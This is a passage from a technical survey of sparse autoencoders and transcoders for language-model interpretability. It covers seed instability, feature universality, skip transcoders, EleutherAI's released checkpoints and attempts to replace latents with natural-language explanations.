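*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives a geometric explanation of how this could happen. A group of features may lie in a small subspace of the model's activations, such as a plane, with several ways to choose directions within it. Suppose one dictionary has two latents at right angles in a plane, and another has the same pair rotated by 60 degrees within that plane. Under the best one-to-one matching, each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its match, so all four are orphans even though both dictionaries cover the same plane.

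A synthetic experiment produced this effect using 100 known features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in varied directions and 20 shared a plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds found the first 80 almost every time, but found each of the other 20 only about a quarter of the time. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, unstable latents in real dictionaries also cluster in reproducible subspaces and contribute little to reconstruction. If so, the seed problem is less serious for reconstruction, but no less serious for a researcher who wants to name and study one particular latent.

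Li's comparison of seeds on Pythia-70M supports the idea that different dictionaries divide up similar information in different ways. Only 20% of decoder vectors had a good match to a single vector from another seed. Li also compared attribution graphs, which record how strongly each latent at one layer affects each latent at the next. Translating a graph from one seed to another recovered 22% of its squared norm with one-to-one matching, and 57% when each latent was translated into a combination of several latents.

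The translation worked less well when Li looked only at active latents. For the part of a graph that involved one seed's active latents, combinations of all of the other seed's latents recovered 85%, but combinations of only its active latents recovered 47%. Most of the difference came from latents just below the TopK cutoff. The drop was almost as large for two runs that started from identical weights but were trained on the data in different orders. Paulo and Belrose kept the data order fixed, so two independently trained dictionaries could differ even more than theirs did.

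### The case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg defend the view that a model has one true set of features. They assume that a model's representation of any text is a sum of at most *K* directions from a fixed list of *M*. If the texts cover enough combinations of features, the list is essentially unique. A different list with fewer directions can describe every text exactly only if some texts need at least 2*K* of them at once.

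They illustrate the idea with someone who always sees trees beside sidewalks and invents a single word for the pair. The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree alone, which requires the combined word plus another for "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient across many situations.

From this assumption, Peng and colleagues derive what they call the recovery principle. With suitable sparsity and nearly optimal training, a dictionary smaller than the full list recovers the features most common in its training data. Larger dictionaries recover more of the list. They tested the consequences on two models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents:

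- About 70% of the latents in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger size they tested.
- Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, most pairs shared none and the highest figure was 15%.
- Broad features in geography, species and word prefixes sometimes disappeared as dictionaries grew, then returned in still larger ones.

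These results conflict less with the seed study than they appear to. Paulo and Belrose also found that small dictionaries overlap more and that the most frequently active latents recur most reliably. Seventy percent of about 4,000 latents is roughly 2,900, or 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. The persistence test therefore shows that a core group of latents is stable, but not whether that group includes most latents in a large dictionary.

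Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries grew, and concluded that dictionaries diverge with scale. Peng and colleagues instead expect larger dictionaries to recover more stable features, provided the sparsity is right. Comparing seeds at several dictionary sizes, with *k* tuned separately for each, would test these claims more directly. The comparison would also need to include language models that predict text, because Peng and colleagues tested dictionaries for embedding models.

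### Similar feature spaces in two Pythia models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared EleutherAI's residual-stream dictionaries for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. They tested whether the latents in each model have similar geometric relations to one another. For example, latents for months might form the same arrangement in both models, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other.

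Lan and colleagues ran both models on the same 30,000 tokens of web text and paired each latent with the latent in the other model whose activations correlated most with its own. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained. They then used SVCCA to compare the decoder vectors. This method reduces each set of vectors to its main directions, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the two sets, and averages those correlations. A score of 1 means the sets match perfectly after a linear transformation.

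The middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M were the most similar. Among layer pairs that didn't include layer 0, nearly all scored significantly higher than random pairings. Groups of latents with related meanings also often had high scores. The table compares layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M. The comparison also shows that EleutherAI's Pythia-70M set includes a residual-stream dictionary for layer 0.

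| Topic | Latent pairs | SVCCA score | Score with shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The shuffled scores rise as the groups get smaller, because fewer points are easier to fit well by chance. The real scores are still much higher. But they apply only to the selected pairs, and a second measure, which compares the distances between latents, gave much lower similarity. The pairing also used little text. With *k* = 16, an average Pythia-70M latent is active only about 15 times in 30,000 tokens, so correlations for rare latents are unreliable. Lan and colleagues varied the amount of text and the dataset and report that the results did not change drastically.

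Lan and colleagues' finding is compatible with the seed study, because two dictionaries can have many unmatched latents and still contain a subset with similar geometry. They also say that a notable share of latents is specific to each dictionary.

### Predicting which latents become active

Li's study relied on the released weights most directly, using dictionaries from three of EleutherAI's Pythia repositories. As described earlier, setting one latent to zero usually changes which latents are active at the next layer. Ordinary attribution graphs miss these changes because they assume that the same latents stay active. Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts the new score of every latent and applies TopK again:

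$$\text{standard graph: } \; m_j\,(s_j + \delta_j) \qquad\qquad \text{margin graph: } \; \text{TopK}(s + \delta)_j$$

Each formula gives the predicted value of latent *j* after the intervention. Here $s_j$ is the latent's original score before TopK, $\delta_j$ is the predicted change in that score, and $m_j$ is 1 if the latent was already active and 0 otherwise.

In the toy dictionary from the first section, latents 4 and 5 are active with scores of 6 and 5, and latent 7 just misses the cutoff with 4.2. Suppose an intervention lowers latent 5's score to 4. Latent 7 then takes its place, so latent 5's value falls to zero and latent 7's rises to 4.2. The margin graph predicts this, but the standard graph predicts a value of 4 for latent 5.

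On the dictionaries for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the margin graph reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But it was worse than the standard graph at predicting the model's output in a test of subject-verb agreement. Li inserted the predicted latent values into the model and measured its preference for the correct verb form. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

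When one latent replaces another, the dictionary's reconstruction jumps, but the model's real activation changes much less. The part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct changes in the opposite direction and cancels the excess. Li's test kept that part fixed, so the jump reached the model's output. Anyone who edits Pythia through these dictionaries faces the same problem.

### New dictionaries for Qwen3

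Other researchers used the library to train dictionaries for models that EleutherAI had not covered. For *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Qwen3 0.6B and 4B with sparsify's default settings and *k* = 192, to find latents that make a model reason step by step without being told to.

The researchers gave each model 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, once with a request for step-by-step reasoning and once without. They then selected the latents whose average activation at the first generated token differed most between the two conditions. They tested steering with one latent at a time, raising its score at that token by a multiple of its average size. They added only the resulting change in the reconstruction to the model's activation, so the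 dictionary's reconstruction error did not affect the model.

| Model | Condition | GSM8K accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Direct answer | 7.9% | 14 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Direct answer with steering | 60.6% | 357 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Step-by-step prompt | 59.7% | 400 |
| Qwen3 4B | Direct answer | 34.5% | 32 |
| Qwen3 4B | Direct answer with steering | 60.0% | 141 |
| Qwen3 4B | Step-by-step prompt | 61.1% | 421 |

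Steering matched the step-by-step prompt on this test, but the longer answers suggest that it worked largely by getting the model to write out its reasoning. The gains were smaller on a logic task, and steering slightly lowered both models' accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Each accuracy figure comes from a single run.

He and colleagues found similar gains on GSM8K for Llama and Gemma models with dictionaries from other developers, so the effect doesn't depend on sparsify. The seed problem doesn't undermine the finding either, because they tested the effect of each latent's direction on the model. With TopK, however, activating a latent that was below the cutoff also deactivates the weakest active latent, so steering can change two latents instead of one.

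### One dictionary for all layers

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) wrote their own training code, based on OpenAI's and EleutherAI's. EleutherAI trains a separate dictionary for each layer, which makes it hard to tell whether a latent at one layer corresponds to a latent at the next. Lawson and colleagues instead trained a single TopK dictionary on residual stream activations from all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate example.

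The usual alternative is to match separate dictionaries after training, but how well they match can depend on their random seeds. Another group had found good matches between adjacent layers in Google's Gemma 2 dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind that all of those dictionaries had started from the same seed, so the matches probably depend on sharing it.

With an expansion factor of 64 and *k* = 32, the multi-layer dictionaries explained 89 to 92% of the variance for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Replacing one layer's activation with its reconstruction raised cross-entropy by 0.40 to 0.57, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about a third or more. Lawson and colleagues nevertheless found the results comparable to those of single-layer dictionaries. Most runs took 12 to 24 hours on one consumer graphics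 card.

Over 10 million tokens, Lawson and colleagues found that most latents were active at several layers. For any single token, however, a latent's activity was usually concentrated at one layer, which varied from token to token. They had expected a latent to become active at one layer and stay active through later ones. Only about 1 to 10% of the variation in a latent's layer occurred within single tokens, so a dictionary for one layer may miss some occasions when the model represents a concept.

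### How widely researchers have used the releases

The table lists the studies whose methods sections show that they directly used EleutherAI's weights or code. Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random transformers, described in the previous section, also used EleutherAI's tools.

| Study | What it used from EleutherAI | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Released weights | Pythia-70M and 160M | Compare feature spaces between models |
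| Li | Released weights | Pythia-70M, standard and deduplicated, and 160M | Predict changes in active latents |
| Paulo and Belrose | Library | Pythia-160M, Llama 3 8B and others | Compare seeds |
| He and colleagues | Library | Qwen3 0.6B and 4B | Trigger step-by-step reasoning |
| Lawson and colleagues | Code that served as a basis for their own | Pythia, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and GPT-2 | Train one dictionary for all layers |

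Ghosh and colleagues and Peng and colleagues respond to EleutherAI's findings, but both groups trained their own dictionaries without using EleutherAI's weights. Ghosh and colleagues do use the same matching method as EleutherAI.

Copies of the code are weaker evidence of research use. FAR AI's repository for Mamba, a type of language model without attention blocks, is a copy of another user's copy. A listing from about two years after its creation showed no recent changes by AlignmentResearch, two stars and no further copies. The repository shows that someone was interested in adapting the library, but not that any research came of it. Hugging Face appears not to track downloads for many of EleutherAI's dictionary repositories, so download figures can't establish how much they were used either.

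All confirmed outside uses of the weights involve Pythia. Several applied studies of Llama 3.1 8B used Llama Scope, another group's dictionaries for that model. Gaps in EleutherAI's coverage are a likely reason. *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation* (2025) used layers 3, 8, 16, 24 and 29, of which EleutherAI's Llama 3.1 sets cover only layer 29. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) used the last layer, which they don't cover. For Pythia-70M, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training new dictionaries for attention and MLP outputs. EleutherAI had released MLP dictionaries for that model, but its model cards and file listings mention none for attention.

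Convenience probably mattered too. The first two of these studies loaded their dictionaries through SAELens, the alternative library described earlier. Lan and colleagues used EleutherAI's weights for Pythia but SAELens for Llama. EleutherAI's first Llama 3 8B set had been online since July 2024, but they found only one Llama 3 dictionary in SAELens. It had 65,536 latents and a Gated design, so it was not one of EleutherAI's.

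## January 2025: skip transcoders

The nine sets of dictionaries described so far are all sparse autoencoders. An SAE splits an activation into latents but doesn't show how the model computed it. In January 2025, Paulo and colleagues recommended replacing SAEs with transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input. They also proposed the skip transcoder, a new version with an added linear term. Nora Belrose had the idea, and Gonçalo Paulo trained most of the models and ran the experiments.

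### Following a latent through an MLP

Suppose a researcher has one SAE for an MLP's input and another for its output, and wants to know which input latents activate a particular output latent. The influence passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. If $z$ is the value of the input latent, $z'$ that of the output latent and $y$ the MLP's output, the effect of a small change in $z$ is

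$$\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor depends on the state of every neuron, so it changes from text to text. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(*z* − 3), raising *z* from 5 to 6 raises the neuron's output by 1, but raising *z* from 1 to 2 leaves the output at 0.

In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an experiment on one text might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent. It wouldn't show whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether the Polish latent has no effect on other texts.

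A transcoder takes the place of the MLP, so the path no longer runs through individual neurons. Latent *i* in one layer's transcoder adds its decoder vector $d_i$ to the residual stream, and latent *j* in a later layer reads the stream with its encoder vector $e_j$. The direct contribution of *i* to the score of *j* is

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.4 and $z_i$ is 5, latent *i* contributes 2. Researchers can therefore look up the connections between latents in the weights, without running the model. This calculation leaves out the normalisation before each MLP, which rescales the vector by a different amount at each token.

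The same calculation shows which tokens directly activate a latent in the first layer. For one such latent in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly endings of Polish and other Eastern European surnames, such as "owsky" and "chenko". Dunefsky and colleagues used such connections, along with activation values, to guess that a latent in layer 8 was active on semicolons in parenthetical citations. They made this guess without reading the texts that activated the latent, and the texts that activated it most strongly confirmed it.

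### The skip term

A skip transcoder computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ is the encoder, $W_2$ is the decoder, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned offsets. Without the $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ term, this is an ordinary TopK transcoder. Both $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ start at zero.

The argument for the skip term concerns rank, the number of independent directions in which a linear map can produce output. Small changes to an input usually leave the same latents active, and as long as they do, the transcoder behaves like a linear map. For a transcoder without a skip term, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write this map, the Jacobian, as

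$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

Each term reads one direction and writes one direction, so it has rank one, and the sum of *k* terms has rank at most *k*. Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 dimensions, so with *k* = 32, small changes to the input in at least 2,016 independent directions have no effect on the transcoder's output. The real MLP doesn't have this limit because its 8,192 neurons can all respond at once.

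Adding $W_{\text{skip}}$ to the sum removes the limit, because this matrix can have full rank. But the matrix is the same for every input, so it can capture only behaviour that is linear across all text. The *k* active latents still have to capture any part of the mapping that changes with the input.

For example, an MLP in four dimensions might halve its input. A skip matrix with 0.5 along its diagonal does this exactly, without any latents. A plain transcoder with *k* = 2 and one latent for each dimension can output only two of the four values. For the input (2, 4, −2, 6), the right output is (1, 2, −1, 3), but the closest it can get is (0, 2, 0, 3), a squared error of 2. The skip term handles this linear behaviour and leaves the latents free for the rest.

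The extra cost is small. A transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B with 131,072 latents has

$$2 \times 2{,}048 \times 131{,}072 \approx 537 \text{ million}$$

weights in its encoder and decoder. The skip matrix adds 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million, an increase of 0.8%. The same number of weights would pay for only 1,024 more latents.

### The comparison with SAEs

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on the same 8 billion tokens, with *k* set to 32, 64 or 128. They left out the auxiliary loss for dead latents. The models studied included Pythia-160M, Llama 3.2 1B and one of Google's Gemma models. Each SAE reconstructed an MLP's output, and each transcoder predicted that output from the MLP's input. The team then used delphi to explain the latents and score the explanations by fuzzing.

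The table shows the results for Pythia-160M with *k* = 32.

| Sparse coder | Fuzzing score | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on MLP output | 74.6% | 1.10% |
| Transcoder | 85.4% | 1.23% |
| Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 0.73% |

The plain transcoder's latents were much easier to explain than the SAE's: the scorer's error rate was about 15%, compared with about 25% for the SAE. But the plain transcoder did more damage to the model's predictions. This is unsurprising, because the SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, while the transcoder has to compute its target from a different vector.

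The plain transcoder increased cross-entropy more than the SAE did, but adding the skip term cut that increase by about 40%, to a third below the SAE's. The skip term raised the fuzzing score by only one point, so most of the gain in interpretability over the SAE came from the transcoder itself.

Plain transcoders had done better in earlier tests by Dunefsky and colleagues, where their advantage over SAEs on MLP outputs seemed to grow with model size. Dunefsky and colleagues trained both kinds of model with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. They also tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for the SAEs, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs.

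### Sparse probing and feature absorption

Explanation scores don't show whether a dictionary has a latent for a particular concept, so Paulo and colleagues also measured sparse probing and feature absorption with SAEBench, a public set of tests for sparse dictionaries.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. A researcher takes texts with known labels, such as positive or negative sentiment, and picks the latents whose average activation differs most between the two groups. A simple classifier then predicts the label from those latents alone, sometimes from just one. If the classifier is accurate, the dictionary probably has a latent that tracks the concept.

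Feature absorption occurs when a specific latent takes over part of a more general one's role. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Activating both on "short" uses two of the *k* latents allowed, so training favours storing the first-letter information in the "short" latent. The general latent is then inactive on "short", and an analyst who has labelled it "begins with S" will find exceptions with no apparent reason. SAEBench tests for absorption with first letters because the correct answer is always known. It counts how often the main latents for a letter miss a word while another latent supplies the information.

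The results on both tests were noisy and didn't clearly favour SAEs or transcoders. The paper's case for transcoders therefore rests mainly on their explanation scores and, for skip transcoders, on reconstruction.

Later results cast doubt on sparse probing. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared skip transcoders with the models' own MLP neurons on 113 classification tasks. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and allowed one unit per task. The scores are average AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

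| Model | Neurons | Skip transcoder | Tasks won by neurons | Tasks won by skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 | 0.817 | 83 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 87 | 8 |

This looks like a strong result for neurons, especially as there were 131,000 skip transcoder latents to choose from. But they also ran a test on 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security", and found that a good probing score can mislead. On Gemma 3 4B, classifiers based on neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988, yet the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never contained the phrase. For latents from one of Google's transcoders, that text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. A neuron can evidently help to predict a label without representing the concept, so neither set of probing results settles which units are better.

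### Whether to switch from SAEs

Paulo and colleagues advise researchers to move from SAEs to transcoders, but they compared transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Many SAEs, including EleutherAI's for Llama 3 8B, are trained on the residual stream, and one MLP's output is only part of that stream. Residual-stream SAEs may also be a stronger baseline, since they had slightly higher explanation scores than MLP SAEs in EleutherAI's earlier tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

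Their reply is that a skip transcoder for an MLP can be converted into one for the residual stream. The layer adds the MLP's output to the vector $x$ that was already there, so it is enough to add the identity matrix $I$ to the skip matrix:

$$x + f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + (W_{\text{skip}} + I)\,x + b_2$$

In models such as Llama, the MLP's input is a normalised copy of $x$, so the identity has to act on the original vector. The conversion needs no further training. It leaves the error unchanged but makes the share of variance explained look higher, because most of the residual stream passes straight through the linear term.

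This only partly answers the objection. The converted transcoder predicts the whole residual stream, but its latents still describe only what one MLP adds to it. A residual-stream SAE at layer 10, by contrast, describes what the stream contains there, including what arrived through attention.

The comparison is also confounded because the SAE's encoder takes the MLP's output while the transcoder's takes the MLP's input. A fuzzing score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so the transcoder's higher scores might come from its encoder's input rather than from the task of predicting the MLP's output.

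Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this problem in a small blind test that compared a transcoder with an SAE trained on MLP inputs. They judged 50 random latents from each, for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. This difference is too small to favour either. A similar test using delphi on thousands of latents would show how much of the ten-point gain on Pythia-160M depends on the choice of baseline.

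The results for Gemma are weak evidence for a different reason. The Gemma SAEs in the SAEBench tests explained only 16.5 to 21.6% of the variance in the activations. Li measured 83 to 94% for EleutherAI's Pythia dictionaries, although those were for the residual stream of much smaller models. A transcoder that beats such poor SAEs might not beat good ones. The missing auxiliary loss may have contributed to the Gemma SAEs' poor reconstruction by leaving more latents dead.

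The explanation scores come from the same group's pipeline and share its weaknesses. Latents that respond to a single token are easy to explain, even in a transformer with random weights, so transcoders could score higher just by learning more of them, without revealing anything about the MLP. The blind test gives a little evidence against this. Among the latents with a clear pattern, 6 of the transcoder's seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 16 of the SAE's.

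What the skip term computes remains unexplained, but its effects are predictable because it is linear. If an earlier latent writes $d_i$ and a later one reads with $e_j$, the path between them through the skip matrix has the fixed strength $e_j \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i$, so skip transcoders keep the main advantage of transcoders. But the matrix is dense, with about 4.2 million weights for Llama 3.2 1B and no labelled parts. If the skip term produces most of an MLP's output, a list of active latents will leave out most of what the MLP does, even when the transcoder as a whole fits well. Researchers can check this by setting all the latents to zero and measuring how much variance the skip term explains alone.

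### Later comparisons

Some later studies adopted the design. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), which tests latents that are either on or off, focuses on skip transcoders because of their reconstruction and explanation scores. Other studies have made new comparisons, most of which favour transcoders over SAEs on MLP outputs.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) compared the two methods on a model whose components were already known. It used a five-layer language model, trained on simple children's stories, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP could be active at a time. This made the neurons easy to interpret. Explanations of them predicted activations with an accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss.

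They then trained an SAE and a plain transcoder on one of the MLPs, each with 8,192 latents and *k* = 8, and checked whether the decoder vectors matched the vectors the neurons write. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's vector and the closest decoder vector was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder's normalised error was also lower, at 0.01 compared with 0.038. The ranking stayed the same with other values of *k* and two other types of dictionary.

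This is a more direct test than explanation scores, but it suits transcoders unusually well. The model's MLPs, unlike those of Llama and Pythia, have the same form as a TopK transcoder, so a transcoder with the right weights could copy an MLP exactly.

*DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar but weaker result for FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator. It compares transcoders, which receive the MLP's input, with SAEs that receive its output but are otherwise identical. The comparison covers three blocks, each of which processes image and text separately. In all six cases, transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output as well as SAEs or modestly better at equal sparsity. The plain transcoder's disadvantage on Pythia-160M is therefore not a general rule, although this comparison measured squared error rather than the effect on the model's predictions.

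The skip transcoder's strongest competitor is the mixture of decoders, proposed in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025). Each active unit in a mixture applies a whole linear map instead of adding a multiple of one vector, which addresses the rank problem without relying on one fixed matrix for all inputs. On language models with up to 3 billion parameters, the mixtures consistently gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than skip transcoders and used fewer parameters. However, the comparison comes from the paper that proposed the mixtures, and a unit that applies a whole matrix is harder to describe than one that writes in a single direction.

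The most serious challenge comes from Shabalin, who also co-wrote the January 2025 paper, and Piotrowski. They examined 13 public transcoders and found that many latents nearly copy a single MLP neuron, with encoder and decoder vectors that both closely match the neuron's. In later layers, these latents often account for around half of all activations. In one skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, about two-thirds of the way through the model, they make up 11.7% of latents but 54.8% of activations.

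Latents that don't copy a neuron seem to match the MLP's computation less closely. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian of one of Google's transcoders had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. With only the neuron-copying latents, the similarity was still about 0.3, while with only the other latents it was about 0.05.

The other latents were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their seed. With about 32,000 latents per transcoder, 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron copies. With a million latents, only 22,000 did. The instability that Paulo and Belrose had found in SAEs therefore affects transcoders too.

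Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried replacing each MLP with its most active neurons and a trained linear correction. This replacement changed the models' predictions less than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLPs' outputs less well. Adding a skip term reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve the predictions, unlike in the January 2025 results. The comparison was uneven because they trained the corrections partly to preserve the models' predictions, but used ready-made transcoders.

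Transcoders still have an advantage in interpretability. In a test where a language model had to match a passage to one of two units, neurons did about as well as transcoder latents at their strongest activations but worse across the full range. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that transcoder latents can separate meanings that neurons mix, such as "red" in Gemma 3 4B, which was spread across three polysemantic neurons. They are unsure whether the model itself represents such latents. Given these results, a latent's match with a neuron or with a second seed is better evidence of what an MLP computes than a high fuzzing score. Shabalin and Piotrowski also suggest, but did not test, that SAEs on MLP outputs may be a better basis than transcoders for tracing connections between latents.

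### The released checkpoints

EleutherAI released skip transcoders for three small models and paired SAEs for two of them, which let other researchers repeat the comparison without training anything. The four paired repositories were online by 26 January 2025, less than a week after DeepSeek released the second model in the table, a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

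| Repository | Type | Latents | Published details |
|---|---|---|---|
| `skip-transcoder-Llama-3.2-1B-131k` | Skip transcoder | 131,072 | No model card |
| `sae-Llama-3.2-1B-131k` | SAE | 131,072 | No model card |
| `skip-transcoder-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k` | Skip transcoder | 65,536 | MLPs at layers 0–15; 10 billion tokens of educational web text; 63 to 99% of variance explained |
| `sae-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k` | SAE | 65,536 | — |
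| `skip-transcoder-SmolLM2-135M-128x` | Skip transcoder | 128 times the model's width | 1 billion tokens; normalised inputs and outputs |

EleutherAI's *skip-transcoder-Llama-3.2-1B-131k* and *sae-Llama-3.2-1B-131k* are the pair closest to the paper, which links to the skip transcoder. They have no model cards, so users have to find *k* and the hookpoints in the configuration files and cannot easily confirm the training data.

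Unlike the cards from 2024, the model card for EleutherAI's *skip-transcoder-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k* includes a measure of fit. The unexplained variance ranges from 1% to 37% across layers, so users may want to check the value for the layer they are studying. According to the card, the set covers the first 15 MLPs, but EleutherAI's file listing has 16 folders, for layers 0 to 15. The model has 28 layers, so the set leaves out the later ones. In other models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron copies were most common in the later layers.

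The third model is SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters. EleutherAI trained *skip-transcoder-SmolLM2-135M-128x* differently from the others, using only 1 billion tokens and signum, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient. EleutherAI normalised the MLP's inputs and outputs during training, so users have to scale activations the same way before passing them to the transcoder, then reverse the scaling on its output before putting it back into the model.

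In the paper, Paulo and colleagues promised to upload their other checkpoints soon. A month later, EleutherAI's *Sparse Autoencoders* collection listed no transcoders for Pythia or Gemma, although delphi's example command uses a skip transcoder for Pythia-160M.

Around mid-2025, a second skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B appeared on EleutherAI's account, *Llama-3.2-1B-mntss-skip-transcoder*. The account also has a version without the skip term, *Llama-3.2-1B-mntss-transcoder-no-skip-sp20*. Comparing the two could show what the skip term contributes in a larger model than Pythia-160M, but the version without it has no model card, so it is unclear whether they differ in other ways.

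Missing details of this kind can make a transcoder unusable. Shabalin and Piotrowski had to work out the activation function of a similarly named Llama 3.2 1B skip transcoder from another account by testing. The transcoder left 15% of the variance unexplained with TopK and 99% with ReLU.

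## Rewriting and circuit tracing with transcoders, 2025 to 2026

Because a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, it can replace the MLP while the language model runs. In January 2025, EleutherAI used this substitution to test whether a written explanation of a latent is good enough to replace the latent itself. Later that year, several groups replaced every MLP with transcoders to trace how a model produces its next token.

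### Explanations in place of an encoder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, replaced the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M with a skip transcoder. They then replaced the transcoder's encoder with a language model that could read the explanations but not the activations:

1. They trained the skip transcoder, with 32,768 latents and *k* = 32, on 8 billion tokens of the Pile.
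2. EleutherAI's pipeline wrote a one-sentence explanation of each latent.
3. For each test passage, Llama 3 8B read a latent's explanation and the passage, with the last token marked. It rated from 0 to 9 how well that token fitted the explanation. The prediction was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave to each.
4. A calibration step, described below, converted the predictions into activation values.
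5. TopK kept the 32 largest values, the transcoder's decoder turned them into an MLP output, and Pythia continued from there to predict the next token.

Every passage needed a rating for every latent, so 10,000 passages took about 327 million ratings. Paulo and Belrose rewrote only one MLP because they expected rewriting all of them at once to make the model unusable.

Calibration was necessary because Llama predicted high activations far too often. Paulo and Belrose used quantile normalisation, which keeps the order of a latent's predictions but gives them the same distribution as its true activations:

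$$\tilde{a} = F_{\text{true}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{pred}}(\hat{a})\big)$$

Here $F_{\text{pred}}(\hat{a})$ is the share of predictions at or below $\hat{a}$, and $F_{\text{true}}^{-1}$ gives the true activation with the same rank. If a latent is active on two tokens in 1,000, with values of 3 and 5, the highest of 1,000 predictions becomes 5, the second highest becomes 3, and the rest become zero.

Paulo and Belrose measured the damage by comparing Pythia's loss with the loss of its earlier checkpoints. The matches are approximate because the checkpoints' loss on these passages did not fall steadily.

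| Change to Pythia-160M | Share of training data seen by a checkpoint with similar loss |
|---|---|
| Skip transcoder replaces the MLP | 25% |
| SAE replaces the residual stream at the same layer | About 10% |
| Skip transcoder with all latents predicted from explanations | 10–15% |
| MLP output set to zero | Similar to the row above |
| Predictions without calibration | Almost none |

The explanations therefore did about as well as having no MLP at all. Replacing only some of the latents didn't help. Replacing the best-explained latents led to only slightly lower loss than setting the same share of latents to zero, and replacing randomly chosen latents led to higher loss. Results for the SAE were similar.

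The zero baseline is slightly unclear, because Paulo and Belrose describe it both as removing the MLP's output and as predicting that every latent is inactive. These differ in a skip transcoder, where the linear term still produces an output when all latents are zero.

### How specific an explanation has to be

The main problem was false positives. Specificity, the share of inactive latents that the predictor correctly treats as inactive, averaged about 80%. Because 32,736 of the 32,768 latents are inactive at any token, a 20% error rate produces about 6,500 false positives alongside the 32 active latents. A specificity of 99% would still produce about 330 false positives, and reducing them to 32 would require about 99.9%.

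Detection scoring in EleutherAI's pipeline gives equal weight to activating and non-activating passages, so an explanation that is right about 80% of each scores 0.80, among the better results in the paper. If every explanation were this accurate on a real token, about 250 latents would be wrongly predicted to be active for each one correctly predicted. Explanations with higher detection scores did have higher specificity and sensitivity, so the scores are useful for ranking explanations, but they don't show whether an explanation could replace the latent.

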